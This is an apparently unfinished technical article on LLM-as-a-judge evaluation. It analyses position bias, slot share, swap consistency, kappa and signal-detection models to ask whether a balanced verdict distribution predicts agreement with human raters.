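# Output balance as a check on LLM judges: does a skewed preference distribution predict poor agreement with humans?

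## How a pairwise judge works and what "balance" measures

An LLM judge is a language model used to evaluate text, most often by giving it a question with two answers and asking which answer is better. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs, with a coin toss deciding which answer comes first in each pair, and it picks the first answer 850 times. The coin puts the better answer first in about half of the pairs, so a judge that responds only to content should pick the first answer about 500 times, with a count outside the range 469 to 531 in about one run in twenty. The count of 850 therefore shows, before anyone reads the answers, that their order is deciding many of the verdicts, although it doesn't show which verdicts are mistaken.

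Output balance is how evenly a judge's verdicts fall across the available options, and it takes very little effort to check. It is an open question whether a lopsided tally predicts poor agreement with human readers, and whether an even one predicts good agreement.

### What judges do, and what checking them costs

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used strong models such as GPT-4 in place of human raters to compare chat assistants on open-ended questions. Such questions have no answer key, and human ratings are slow to collect. LLM judges have since been used for much more than ranking chatbots. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe judges that label training data, check an agent's steps, and act as the reward model in reinforcement learning. Some safety research also depends on them. In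 *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), LLM judges produced every score for how much a model showed awareness of being tested, and one author rated 65 transcripts by hand as a check.

Hand checks of this sort stay small because human labels are expensive and slow to collect. Zheng and colleagues paid $20 for judging 20 questions. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, paid annotators $25 an hour to compare answers in seven languages on five criteria and give written reasons. Each pair took 12 minutes, so the 2,205 pairs come to about 440 hours and $11,000. Experts are even scarcer. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) concerns an AI coach for dental hygiene students, whose teachers cannot grade all the output, and a judge that passes inspection there may be out of date within months. *Metric Match* (2026) points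 out that measuring a judge's reliability takes the same human annotations that the judge should make unnecessary. These problems make a label-free check, a test of a judge that needs no human labels, appealing.

### From prompt to verdict

The default prompt of Zheng and colleagues is typical. It tells the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to explain its reasoning briefly before giving a verdict. It also tells the model not to let the order or length of the answers influence its verdict. The user's question follows, then the answers from "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The model must end with a single letter, either A or B for the better answer or C for a tie. Other prompts remove the tie option and force a choice or, as Gu and colleagues note, split it into "both good" and "both bad".

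There are two common ways to read the verdict. A program can search the generated text for the letter, which fails when the model doesn't follow the format; the weakest of the twelve judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested gave a usable verdict only 62.7% of the time. Or the user can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens "A" and "B" at the point where the verdict belongs, and take the likelier one. *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2024) defines the verdict this way.

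The place in which an answer appears is its slot, A for the first and B for the second. The slot share p is the fraction of comparisons in which the judge picks slot A:

p = (number of pairs on which "A" is likelier than "B") / (number of pairs)

Each verdict counts equally towards p, regardless of the probability behind it. A pair on which the model gives "A" a probability of 0.51 adds as much as one on which it gives 0.99, so a slight but constant lean towards "A" can produce a large imbalance if many of the pairs are close.

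### Three kinds of skew

Skew is the distance between a judge's output shares and the shares expected from a sound judge. Those expected shares differ across three cases that people often confuse.

Slot skew is a lean towards the first or the second place. The design of the test sets the target slot share. If chance decides the order, the better answer sits in slot A half of the time, whatever the answers are like, and a sound judge's slot share approaches one half as the number of pairs grows. If the judge sees every pair in both orders, each answer occupies each slot once and the target is exactly one half. Skew is therefore |p − 1/2|, which is 0.35 in the opening case. If the order is neither randomised nor balanced, the target can differ from one half. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, note that the benchmark RewardBench always stores the correct answer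 in slot A, so a perfect judge would have a slot share of 1 on the unshuffled data.

Label skew is a lean towards a verdict such as "accept", "success" or "tie". The right share of each verdict depends on the items. In the data of Mikhailov and colleagues, human annotators called 94.6% of pairs a tie on safety but only 13.8% a tie on overall quality. A judge that answers "tie" 90% of the time would be close to the human share on safety and far from it on quality, and a user needs human labels to tell the difference. In *The RAT* (2026), a GPT-4o-mini judge of question-answering systems recognised most successes but also passed many failures, so it overstated the success rate. Detecting this skew required human annotations. A user also cannot carry a correction over from one test to the next. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash is the most lenient judge on one benchmark and among the harshest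 on another.

The last kind of skew is towards a system or a style, such as long answers, formatted answers, or answers from the judge's own model family. It is hard to measure because one system may really be better. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open-weight models judged one another's answers. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look heavily biased (+0.160) and Yi unbiased (−0.004), but these scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers. When the researchers instead held the answers fixed and compared judges, Qwen and Yi favoured their own families equally, by 0.076. This corrected figure is still relative to the other judges on the panel, so it would not reveal a preference that all the judges share.

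An experimenter can set a target for style by building pairs that should tie. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this with padded and reformatted versions of answers, and counts any preference as bias. But such pairs are artificial. In the style set, the formatted answer is also always in slot A, so a preference for the first slot would look like a preference for formatting unless the experimenter also swaps the order. For ordinary data, slot skew is the only one of these skews whose target a user knows in advance.

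Zhou and colleagues use "preference fairness" to mean how close the output shares are to an even split, not fairness between social groups. Gu and colleagues use the same phrase for a different measure, the extent to which a judge favours answers in a certain position.

### Measuring agreement and consistency

Human agreement is the fraction of items on which the judge and a human give the same label. It depends heavily on how ties are treated. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66% of votes when ties were included and 85% when they were excluded. The human experts agreed with one another on 81% of the untied votes. Some studies use a different score, such as the Spearman's rank correlation reported by Zhou and colleagues, which measures how similarly the judge and humans order the texts.

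Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for what two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. With o for the observed agreement and e for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose that humans also labelled the 1,000 pairs of the opening case, with this invented result:

| | Human picks A | Human picks B | Total |
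|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks A | 450 | 400 | 850 |
| Judge picks B | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The judge and the human agree on 450 + 100 = 550 pairs, so o = 0.55. By chance they would both pick A with probability 0.85 × 0.5 and both pick B with probability 0.15 × 0.5, which gives e = 0.50 and κ = 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10. If a judge instead accepts 900 of 1,000 essays and humans also accept 900, chance agreement is e = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so even 84% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.11. Most of that agreement is due to the high base rate, the share of items to which humans give a certain label.

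Published kappas also need to be checked for how they treat ties. Norman and colleagues report an agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and attribute the gap to chance agreement. But their agreement figure omits the items that humans called ties, while their kappa appears to include them. If the three labels were equally common, correcting for chance would lower 0.849 only to about 0.77, well above the reported 0.511.

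Two more measures need no human labels. Swap consistency is the fraction of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer after the two answers swap positions. Repeating the question in the same order can miss this kind of instability. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026), four small judges saw 100 pairs twice in the same order and changed no verdicts, but swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge. If the prompt allows ties, a stable judge should keep them after the swap. By that standard, the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising inside chatbot answers, erred 31.4% of the time on average. When ties are possible, a swap consistency of one half has no special meaning, because the chance level depends on how often the judge declares a tie (*mimeo*, 2026).

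A slot lock is a pair of answers for which the judge picks the same slot in both orders, so its verdict depends on position rather than on the answer. If a human prefers one of the answers, exactly one of the two verdicts matches that preference. A judge can lock on either slot. In *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in both orders and locked on the second slot for 794 pairs and on the first for one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash locked on the second slot for 68 pairs and on the first for 38.

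These counts show what the slot share measures. Leave ties aside, and let a and b be the fractions of pairs that lock on slot A and slot B. A consistent pair contributes one pick of slot A in its two showings, a pair locked on A contributes two, and a pair locked on B none. Over both orders, then,

p = 1/2 + (a − b)/2, while swap consistency = 1 − a − b.

The slot share measures only the difference between the share of pairs locked on slot A and the share locked on slot B. A judge with 30% of pairs locked on each slot therefore has a perfectly even output but a swap consistency of 40%. A large skew, however, guarantees many locks. If the slot share over both orders is 0.85, at least 70% of pairs lock on slot A. Real judges come close to that skew. In the panel of Awuni and colleagues, the first slot won 77.8% of the time and the two orders agreed on 44.6% of pairs. By the formula, these figures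 imply that nearly all of the reversals favoured the first slot.

### Position bias in the MT-Bench paper

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the answer shown in a particular position. Peiyi Wang and colleagues reported in May 2023 that the order of answers could change which of two chatbots won. In June, Zheng and colleagues measured the effect in three leading models of the time. They had GPT-3.5 write two answers to the first turn of each question in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, then showed each pair to every judge in both orders.

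| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favours first slot | Favours second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

Ignoring ties and format errors, Claude-v1's row corresponds to a slot share of about 0.88, slightly worse than the opening case. Part of its bias was towards a name. After the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, its consistency rose to 56.2% and the remaining bias was towards the second slot.

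This was a hard test, since two answers from one model are often nearly equal in quality. With GPT-4 as judge and answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, 98.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap. A simple model in Zhang and colleagues explains why. In it, θ is how strongly the judge favours one answer on its content, and β is its lean towards the first slot. The log-odds of a verdict for that answer are 2(θ + β) when it comes first and 2(θ − β) when it comes second. The same answer wins both times if θ is larger than β in size, and the same slot wins both times if θ is smaller. A verdict from one order reflects only the combined effect of the two terms, so it can't be used to separate them. The model also implies that skew depends on both the judge and the set of pairs, because the same β does little harm when one answer is much better and a lot when the two are close.

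### Two forms of the claim

The weak claim about balance is that strong slot skew is a warning. If pairs are randomly ordered and a judge picks one slot far more than half the time, order is deciding verdicts that content should decide. The results of Shaik and colleagues fit this claim. On JudgeBench, a benchmark whose pairs have an objectively correct choice, their judges' verdicts in the original order matched the reference on 60–69% of the pairs where the verdict stayed the same after a swap, and on 47–51% of the pairs where it changed. The second range is expected, because a verdict that changes is right in one order and wrong in the other. The better performance of the stable verdicts is more informative, though 60–69% agreement does not show that a judge is good.

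The strong form of the claim is that balance ranks judges or prompts by quality, so a user can choose the most even one and expect it to agree best with humans. Zhou and colleagues come close to stating this. They found that agreement with humans follows a near-quadratic curve that peaks close to an even split, and they write that instructions with more skewed decisions "always degrade the evaluation alignment". They then build a method that searches for the prompt with the most even output. Their curve compares prompts given to one model, so ranking different models by balance needs separate evidence.

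There was early reason to doubt the strong form. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt, its swap consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5% and its lean towards the first slot nearly disappeared, but its agreement with humans stayed about the same. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. Inconsistency is concentrated in close pairs, which matter least for working out which system is better overall, so a judge can be inconsistent on many of them and still rank the systems as humans would.

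## What arithmetic alone says about skew and agreement

Part of the link between skew and agreement with humans follows from arithmetic alone, for any judge and any texts. The derivations below are original except where cited. They assume that the answers appear in random order, that neither the judge nor the human declares a tie, and that humans prefer the answer in each position half the time, which random order nearly guarantees in a large sample.

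### Limits from the slot share

Suppose the judge that picked slot A on 850 of 1,000 pairs is compared with humans who picked it on 500. At most 500 of the judge's slot A picks can agree with the humans, so at least 350 disagree, and agreement can't exceed 65%. Humans picked slot B on the other 500 pairs, so at most 500 of the judge's slot A picks can disagree with them. At least 350 therefore agree, and agreement can't fall below 35%.

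To generalise this, it helps to split the judge's accuracy in two. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does so with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. It measures how often a judge agrees with humans when they prefer the model Alpaca-13B, and separately how often it agrees when they prefer the opposing model. The same split works for slots. Let h_A be the judge's rate of agreement on pairs where the human picks slot A, and h_B its rate on pairs where the human picks slot B. Each kind makes up half of the pairs, so

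agreement = (h_A + h_B)/2, and p = (h_A + 1 − h_B)/2 = 1/2 + (h_A − h_B)/2.

The mean of the two rates is the agreement, and half of their difference is the skew, with a sign for its direction. In the invented table of the previous section, the judge matched 90% of the human picks of slot A and 20% of the human picks of slot B, which gives an agreement of 0.55 and a skew of 0.35. Turning the equations round gives h_A = agreement + (p − 1/2) and h_B = agreement − (p − 1/2). Neither rate can be below 0 or above 1, and therefore

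|p − 1/2| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |p − 1/2|.

| Slot share p | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The table is symmetric, so it gives the same limits for slot shares of 0.3, 0.1 and 0. (The symmetry depends on the even human labels.)

Skew pushes both the highest and the lowest possible agreement towards 50%. A heavily skewed judge can therefore neither be excellent nor reliably prefer the worse answer. At p = 1, the judge always picks the first answer, so its verdict carries no information and is right only when the random ordering put the better answer first.

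An even output is compatible with any level of agreement with humans. A program that picks a slot at random has an even output and an agreement of 0.5. A judge that always picks the answer the human rejects also has an even output, but its agreement is 0. If a judge always picks the longer answer, its output is even and its agreement depends on how often the humans prefer the longer answer. Any rule that responds only to the texts produces an even split when the answers are in random order, because the answer it picks appears in each slot equally often.

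Zhou and colleagues justify their method by arguing that, given enough randomly sampled pairs, an unbiased judge should have uniform output shares by the law of large numbers. That is correct for slots in random order. But searching for the prompt with the most even output relies on the converse, that even output indicates a good judge, which is false.

The limits are more useful for inferring skew from agreement than the reverse. If the assumptions hold, a judge that agrees with humans on 85% of pairs, as GPT-4 did on untied votes in the data of Zheng and colleagues, must have a slot share between 0.35 and 0.65. Every very good prompt therefore falls in that window, so a collection that includes some very good prompts and some heavily skewed ones must show a relation between balance and agreement. That relation is weak evidence that balance can pick the best prompt within the window, because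 the limits still allow any order there.

Cohen's kappa adds no information beyond raw agreement here. When slots are in random order, so that humans choose each slot half of the time, chance agreement is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 1/2 at every slot share p. Kappa is then twice the agreement minus 1, so it only rescales raw agreement and doesn't add the extra penalty for a lopsided judge that people sometimes expect from a chance-corrected score. Its ceiling is 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, or 0.6 at a slot share of 0.7 and 0.2 at 0.9.

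### What both orders add

Now suppose that the judge sees every pair in both orders. The answer that the human prefers then occupies each slot exactly once, so the even split of human choices is exact and no longer an assumption. Let L1 be the share of pairs locked on the first slot and L2 the share locked on the second (a and b in the previous section). Let C be the swap consistency and q the agreement with humans on the consistent pairs only. As before,

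p = 1/2 + (L1 − L2)/2, and C = 1 − L1 − L2.

A consistent pair gives two right verdicts or two wrong ones, and a fraction q of these pairs give two right ones. A locked pair always gives one right verdict and one wrong one. Across all showings,

agreement = Cq + (1 − C)/2 = 1/2 + C(q − 1/2).

The slot share doesn't appear in this formula. What matters is how many pairs get a stable verdict, and how good the stable verdicts are. Balance enters only because the difference between L1 and L2 can't be larger than their sum, which means that

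C ≤ 1 − 2|p − 1/2|.

The two sides are equal when every lock is on the same slot. Locks on opposite slots cancel in p but not in C, and a few invented judges show what this does to agreement:

| Judge | L1 | L2 | p | C | q | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No locks | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Locks on the first slot only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Locks on both slots | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
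| Coin flip | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Suppose someone starts with a prompt that behaves like the second row and rewords it until the output is even. If the rewording removes the locks on the first slot, agreement rises from 0.71 to 0.80. If it instead adds locks on the second slot, the output becomes just as even, but agreement falls to 0.62. The slot share is the same in both cases, but swap consistency differs.

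The last row shows that a judge can have a perfectly balanced slot share even when its verdicts are worthless. This judge flips a coin each time it is shown a pair. It picks slot A both times for a quarter of the pairs, slot B both times for another quarter, and the same answer both times for the remaining half by chance.

Awuni and colleagues analyse a more general version of this judge. In their noise model, a judge has a stable preference for one answer in each pair and picks that answer with probability r, independently in each showing. Its choices in the two orders disagree with probability 2r(1 − r), which is at most one half. By symmetry, these reversals favour each slot equally often, so the output stays balanced however noisy the judge is. A reversal rate above 50% must have another cause, and position bias is an obvious candidate. The judge in the third row, with 60% reversals and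 an even output, would have to lean strongly towards the first slot on some pairs and the second on others.

A roughly even total can hide leans on individual questions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges on 29 questions with repeated runs. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the first answer won the majority on 17 questions (59%), which is not significantly different from an even split. Yet 24 questions showed a significant lean towards one slot. At least seven of these leans must have been towards the second slot, since the first answer had a majority on only 17 questions, and they partly cancelled the others in the total. A lean on a single question is evidence of position bias only if the answers also changed places between runs, because otherwise one of them may just be better.

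In the panel of Awuni and colleagues, by contrast, nearly all locks are on the first slot. Its four model families differed a lot in how often they reversed. By the identity, even if every stable verdict matched the human's (q = 1), agreement in a single showing could not exceed (1 + C)/2. Setting ties aside, that ceiling is 0.79 for Qwen, which reversed on 42.1% of pairs, 0.76 for Llama, 0.73 for Yi and 0.61 for Gemma, which reversed on 78.8%.

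Awuni and colleagues also calculate how often Gemma would pick the first slot if it ignored content completely. A judge that picks the first slot with probability f in every showing reverses on a fraction f² + (1 − f)² of pairs, so Gemma's reversal rate gives f ≈ 0.88. The rates for Llama and Qwen are below 50%, so noise alone could account for them, and the reversal rate can't separate noise from a mild position bias. The slot share adds information to swap consistency here, because a consistent position bias moves it away from one half but noise does not.

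### A judge that sometimes defaults to one slot

The limits give the range of agreement possible at a given slot share. Predicting where agreement falls in that range requires a model of how the bias works, and two simple models give curves of different shapes.

In the simplest model, the judge ignores the content of some pairs and picks slot A for them in either order. On all other pairs it gives a consistent verdict that agrees with the human with probability q. If g is the share of pairs on which it defaults, then L1 = g and L2 = 0. The slot share is 1/2 + g/2, the swap consistency is 1 − g, and so

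agreement = 1/2 + (1 − |2p − 1|)(q − 1/2).

The absolute value covers a default to slot B as well. Agreement peaks at q for an even split and falls linearly to 1/2 at p = 0 and p = 1. With q = 0.8, a slot share of 0.75 means that the judge defaults on half of the pairs, and agreement is 0.65. At this q, every percentage point of skew lowers agreement by 0.6 points.

The model assumes that q stays the same as defaults increase, which means the judge defaults equally often on easy and hard pairs. That seems unlikely, because judges mostly reverse on close pairs, as the previous section described, and they would agree with humans less often on those pairs anyway. Suppose that 60% of pairs are easy, with agreement at 0.95, and 40% are hard, with agreement at 0.575, so overall agreement is 0.80. If the judge now always picks slot A on the hard pairs but not on the easy ones, its slot share rises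 to 0.7 and agreement falls only to 0.77, compared with the 0.68 that the tent predicts.

### A judge with a shifted threshold

A better-known model comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people perceive faint sounds and lights. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes an observer who has some inner measure of the evidence, such as how loud a sound seems, and answers "yes" when it exceeds a threshold, or criterion. Performance then depends on two separate things, sensitivity (how well the evidence distinguishes the two cases) and response bias (where the observer puts the threshold). The paper mentions that radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-rays differently. This was partly because some needed less evidence than others to call an image positive.

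A pairwise judge performs what psychologists call a forced-choice task, since it must pick one of two answers. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) reports that most laboratories prefer these tasks to yes-or-no tasks because they are supposed to be free of response bias, even though they need more trials. But according to Stanislaw and Todorov, the proportion of correct choices measures pure sensitivity only if the observer doesn't favour any of the alternatives in advance. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* notes that participants who must say which of two intervals contained a signal tend to be biased towards one interval. An LLM judge that leans towards one slot has much the same problem.

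Suppose that for each pair the judge has evidence x that the answer in slot A is better. If the human prefers that answer, x is normally distributed with mean d and standard deviation 1. If the human prefers the answer in slot B, the mean is −d. The judge picks slot A when x is greater than −c. With c = 0 it favours neither slot, and a positive c makes it pick slot A on weaker evidence. (In the notation of Stanislaw and Todorov, the sensitivity d′ is 2d, and their bias measure has the opposite sign to c.) The noise in x represents variation between pairs, including every way the judge's standards differ from the human's, so a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt can still be noisy in this sense.

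Write Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, so that Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The judge's rates of agreement are h_A = Φ(d + c) and h_B = Φ(d − c). From the equations for the slot share,

agreement = [Φ(d + c) + Φ(d − c)]/2, and p = 1/2 + [Φ(d + c) − Φ(d − c)]/2.

For a small c, both expressions simplify. Let φ be the normal density, the height of the bell curve. The slot share moves in proportion to the shift, p − 1/2 ≈ φ(d)c. In the agreement, the effects of order c cancel, because what the judge gains on pairs where the human picks slot A it loses on the others. What remains is a loss of (d/2)φ(d)c². Replacing c by (p − 1/2)/φ(d) gives

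agreement ≈ Φ(d) − [d/(2φ(d))](p − 1/2)²,

which is a parabola with its peak at an even split.

When d = 0.84, an unbiased judge has an agreement of 0.80. The density φ(0.84) is about 0.28, so the formula becomes 0.80 − 1.5(p − 1/2)². At p = 0.7 it gives 0.74. At p = 0.9 it gives 0.56, while the exact expressions give 0.59, because a slot share that extreme needs a large shift and the formula is less accurate for large shifts. The next table compares the exact values with the tent and with the ceiling from counting.

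| Slot share p | Default to one slot (q = 0.8) | Shifted threshold (d = 0.84) | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Landy shows that when both cases are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold is the point where the evidence favours neither case. The second curve has a flat top because moving the threshold slightly away from that point reverses only verdicts that were already close to coin flips, which makes the judge only slightly worse. Moving it further also reverses verdicts backed by clear evidence, which does more harm.

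The identity from the two orders also shows this difference. If swapping the answers doesn't change the judge's evidence about a pair, the judge locks on slot A whenever that evidence is weaker than c in either direction, and never on slot B. Swap consistency is therefore 1 − 2|p − 1/2| in both models, and they differ only in q, the agreement on pairs without a lock. In the tent, q stays at 0.80. Under a shifted threshold, the locks remove the doubtful pairs first, so q rises from 0.80 at p = 0.5 to 0.90 at p = 0.7 and 0.97 at p = 0.9. Verdicts in both orders and some human labels are enough to check which pattern a judge follows.

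Landy describes a parallel contrast between theories of human perception. Researchers usually plot an observer's rate of correct "yes" answers against the rate of false ones as response bias varies. Signal detection theory predicts a smooth curve. Threshold theories, in which the observer either detects the signal or doesn't and sometimes says "yes" regardless, predict two straight lines. The judge that defaults to one slot behaves like the observer in threshold theories.

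### What the shape changes

The choice of model matters in practice near the centre, where a search for balanced prompts would end up. Moving from a slot share of 0.55 to 0.50 gains 3 points of agreement in the tent model, but only about 0.4 points in the shifted-threshold model. A sample of 1,000 labelled pairs measures an agreement of 0.80 with a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a 0.4-point gain would be almost impossible to detect. If the shifted-threshold model is right, a user should worry about slot shares like 0.8 but need not choose between 0.52 and 0.55.

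The models also give different estimates of how much agreement a user would gain by removing a skew. The judge in the opening case has an agreement of 0.55 at a slot share of 0.85. If it defaults to slot A on some pairs, the tent formula gives q = 0.67, so removing the default would raise agreement by 12 points. If its threshold has shifted, its two rates of 0.9 and 0.2 imply d = 0.22 and c = 1.06. Moving the threshold back to neutral would then raise agreement only to 0.59, so the skew would not be the judge's main problem, even though it is the most visible one.

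A good quadratic fit isn't enough to decide between the models. For prompts spread evenly on both sides of one half, a parabola accounts for 94% of the variance of a perfect tent, so the near-quadratic curve that Zhou and colleagues observed is compatible with either shape. Their score is also a rank correlation, to which these formulas apply only loosely.

Better evidence for a shifted threshold comes from work that fits such a model to judges directly. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges in both orders. Like Zhang and colleagues, they combine the difference in quality between the answers with a fixed lean towards one slot, an approach that goes back to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. This is a shifted threshold with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, use a similar model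 and derive what the order effect does to a judge's apparent sensitivity. If an answer is better by x, a judge with sensitivity γ and position effect β prefers it, averaged over the two orders, with probability

m(x) = [σ(γx + β) + σ(γx − β)]/2,

where σ is the logistic function. Let D be the judge's net preference for the first slot between equally good answers, that is, the probability of picking the first minus the probability of picking the second. Near x = 0, the position effect multiplies the judge's response to quality by 1 − D². This is a parabola again, since D is 2(p − 1/2) for such pairs. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has D = 0.8 and keeps 36% of its response to quality. If it defaulted to the first slot instead, it would keep 1 − |D|, or 20%.

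Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on real judges. They estimated position effects on 594 prompts, then fitted each judge's sensitivity on 198 other prompts, with and without the position effect. For the 15 judges with usable estimates, the ratio of the two sensitivities was on average 1.03 times the predicted 1 − D², and the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.99. For Llama-4-Scout, the fitted sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when the fit included the position effect. The test supports the shifted threshold as a description of how these judges combine quality and position. But it used no human labels, so it measures sensitivity to quality as the judges collectively rate it, which may differ from quality as humans rate it.

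Under their formula, a poor judge can also look balanced. If both answers are equally good, m(0) is exactly 1/2 for any β, so averaging over the two orders makes even a badly biased judge look balanced without strengthening its weak response to quality.

### Sensitivity sets the height and the curvature

In the parabola, the penalty for skew depends on d. At a slot share of 0.7, a judge with d = 0.25, which would agree with humans 60% of the time at best, loses about 1 percentage point of agreement, while the judge with d = 0.84 loses 6. At d = 0 the curve is flat. Agreement is then [Φ(c) + Φ(−c)]/2, which is 1/2 for every c, so a more even output doesn't improve agreement if the judge can't tell good answers from bad ones. If d is negative, because the judge tends to prefer what humans reject, the curve turns upside down and skew raises agreement towards 1/2. Balance and agreement should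 therefore have little relation, or even a reversed one, on a task that is too hard for the judge.

Both models vary only the bias, so each produces a single curve. Rewording a real prompt may change both how well the judge recognises the better answer and how strongly it leans towards a slot, in which case each prompt lies on its own curve. A prompt with d = 0.84 and a slot share of 0.7 reaches an agreement of 0.74, while a perfectly balanced prompt with d = 0.5 reaches only 0.69. Selecting for balance would therefore pick the worse prompt. Balance ranks prompts correctly only if rewording them changes the lean a lot and the sensitivity little, which has to be tested by experiment.

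## Experiments that vary only the prompt

Experiments that change only the prompt, not the model or the texts, can show whether a new wording mostly changes a judge's lean or also changes its sensitivity. The main experiment of this kind is by Zhou and colleagues, who found a very strong link between output balance and agreement with humans. They took the idea from text classification, where researchers had already found its main strengths and weaknesses.

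### Label balance in few-shot classification

A few-shot prompt shows a language model a few solved examples before the item it must label. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found that the order of these examples can determine whether the model does better than chance. They tried all 24 orders of four labelled sentences from SST-2, a set of film reviews, with models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. Some orders gave an accuracy above 85%, and others about 50%, which is chance for two labels. Under most of the low-accuracy orders, the model gave one label far more often than the other.

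They turned this into a selection rule that needs no labelled test data. The model continues each candidate prompt to produce new sentences, which serve as unlabelled probes. It then labels the probes under every order of the examples. With p_v for the share of probes that receive label v, the score of an order is its global entropy, or GlobalE:

GlobalE = −Σ p_v log p_v

The score is highest when all labels are equally common. Lu and colleagues kept the four orders with the highest scores. Across eleven tasks, these orders gave a 13% relative improvement in accuracy over the average order. For a GPT-2 model with 0.8 billion parameters on SST-2, accuracy was 74.5% for the average order, 84.8% for the selected orders, and 88.9% for the four orders that were truly best.

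Selecting for balance gained almost nothing when models could not do the task. The GPT-2 models stayed close to chance on two datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another. The signal detection model predicts this result, because a judge without sensitivity has the same agreement at every slot share. The largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, had little to gain on easy tasks, and its accuracy on SST-2 was 93.9% with or without selection.

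GlobalE also assumes that the true labels are roughly even. Xu, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Example Ordering Guided by Label Distributions*, replaced this assumption with the label shares that a user knows to be right. Let P(y) be the model's average probability for label y over a set of unlabelled items, and Q(y) the known share of that label. They choose the order of examples with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence,

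D = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)],

which is zero when the two distributions match. They tested the method on 13 datasets. For two models with 13 billion parameters and two ways of scoring the labels, they compared the known shares with an even target. On datasets with uneven labels, the known shares raised accuracy by 1.7 to 3.1 points. On balanced datasets they made a difference of at most 0.6 points in three of the four combinations, and 2.7 points in the fourth.

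In their results, selecting for an even split could pick worse prompts than the average even on balanced datasets, where an even split was the right target. With one of the two scoring methods, GlobalE lowered the accuracy of the model OPT-13B on these datasets from 85.4% to 83.4%.

Unknown label shares aren't a problem with a pairwise judge. If the responses are shown in random order, the better one is equally likely to be in either slot, so a user who selects prompts for an even split between slots is matching a known prior. But a prompt that produces an even split can still be a bad one, as in the OPT-13B result.

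### Correcting the scores instead of choosing the prompt

Calibration methods leave the prompt unchanged and adjust the model's probabilities. *LAMPO* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains the oldest of these, contextual calibration. The user replaces the input with meaningless text such as "N/A", records the probability of each label, and divides the probabilities for real inputs by these values. If a model gives "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 on "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.4 on a real review, division gives 0.86 and 1.33, so the verdict changes from "positive" to "negative".

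Qin and colleagues object that the method assumes a sound model has no preference on an empty input. That is doubtful when one of the labels is "neutral" or "not hateful", since "N/A" is both neutral and not hateful. The assumption is more reasonable for a pairwise judge choosing between two slots. Batch calibration, from an earlier paper by some of Zhou's group, instead estimates the model's lean from its scores on a batch of real inputs.

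In the signal detection model, this kind of correction changes the threshold c but not the sensitivity d. If prompts differed only in their threshold, calibration should make them perform almost equally well. When Lu and colleagues applied contextual calibration to a GPT-2 model, accuracy rose a great deal, but large differences between example orders remained. The order of the examples therefore seems to affect sensitivity as well as the threshold, and output balance reflects only the threshold.

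### The curve of Zhou and colleagues

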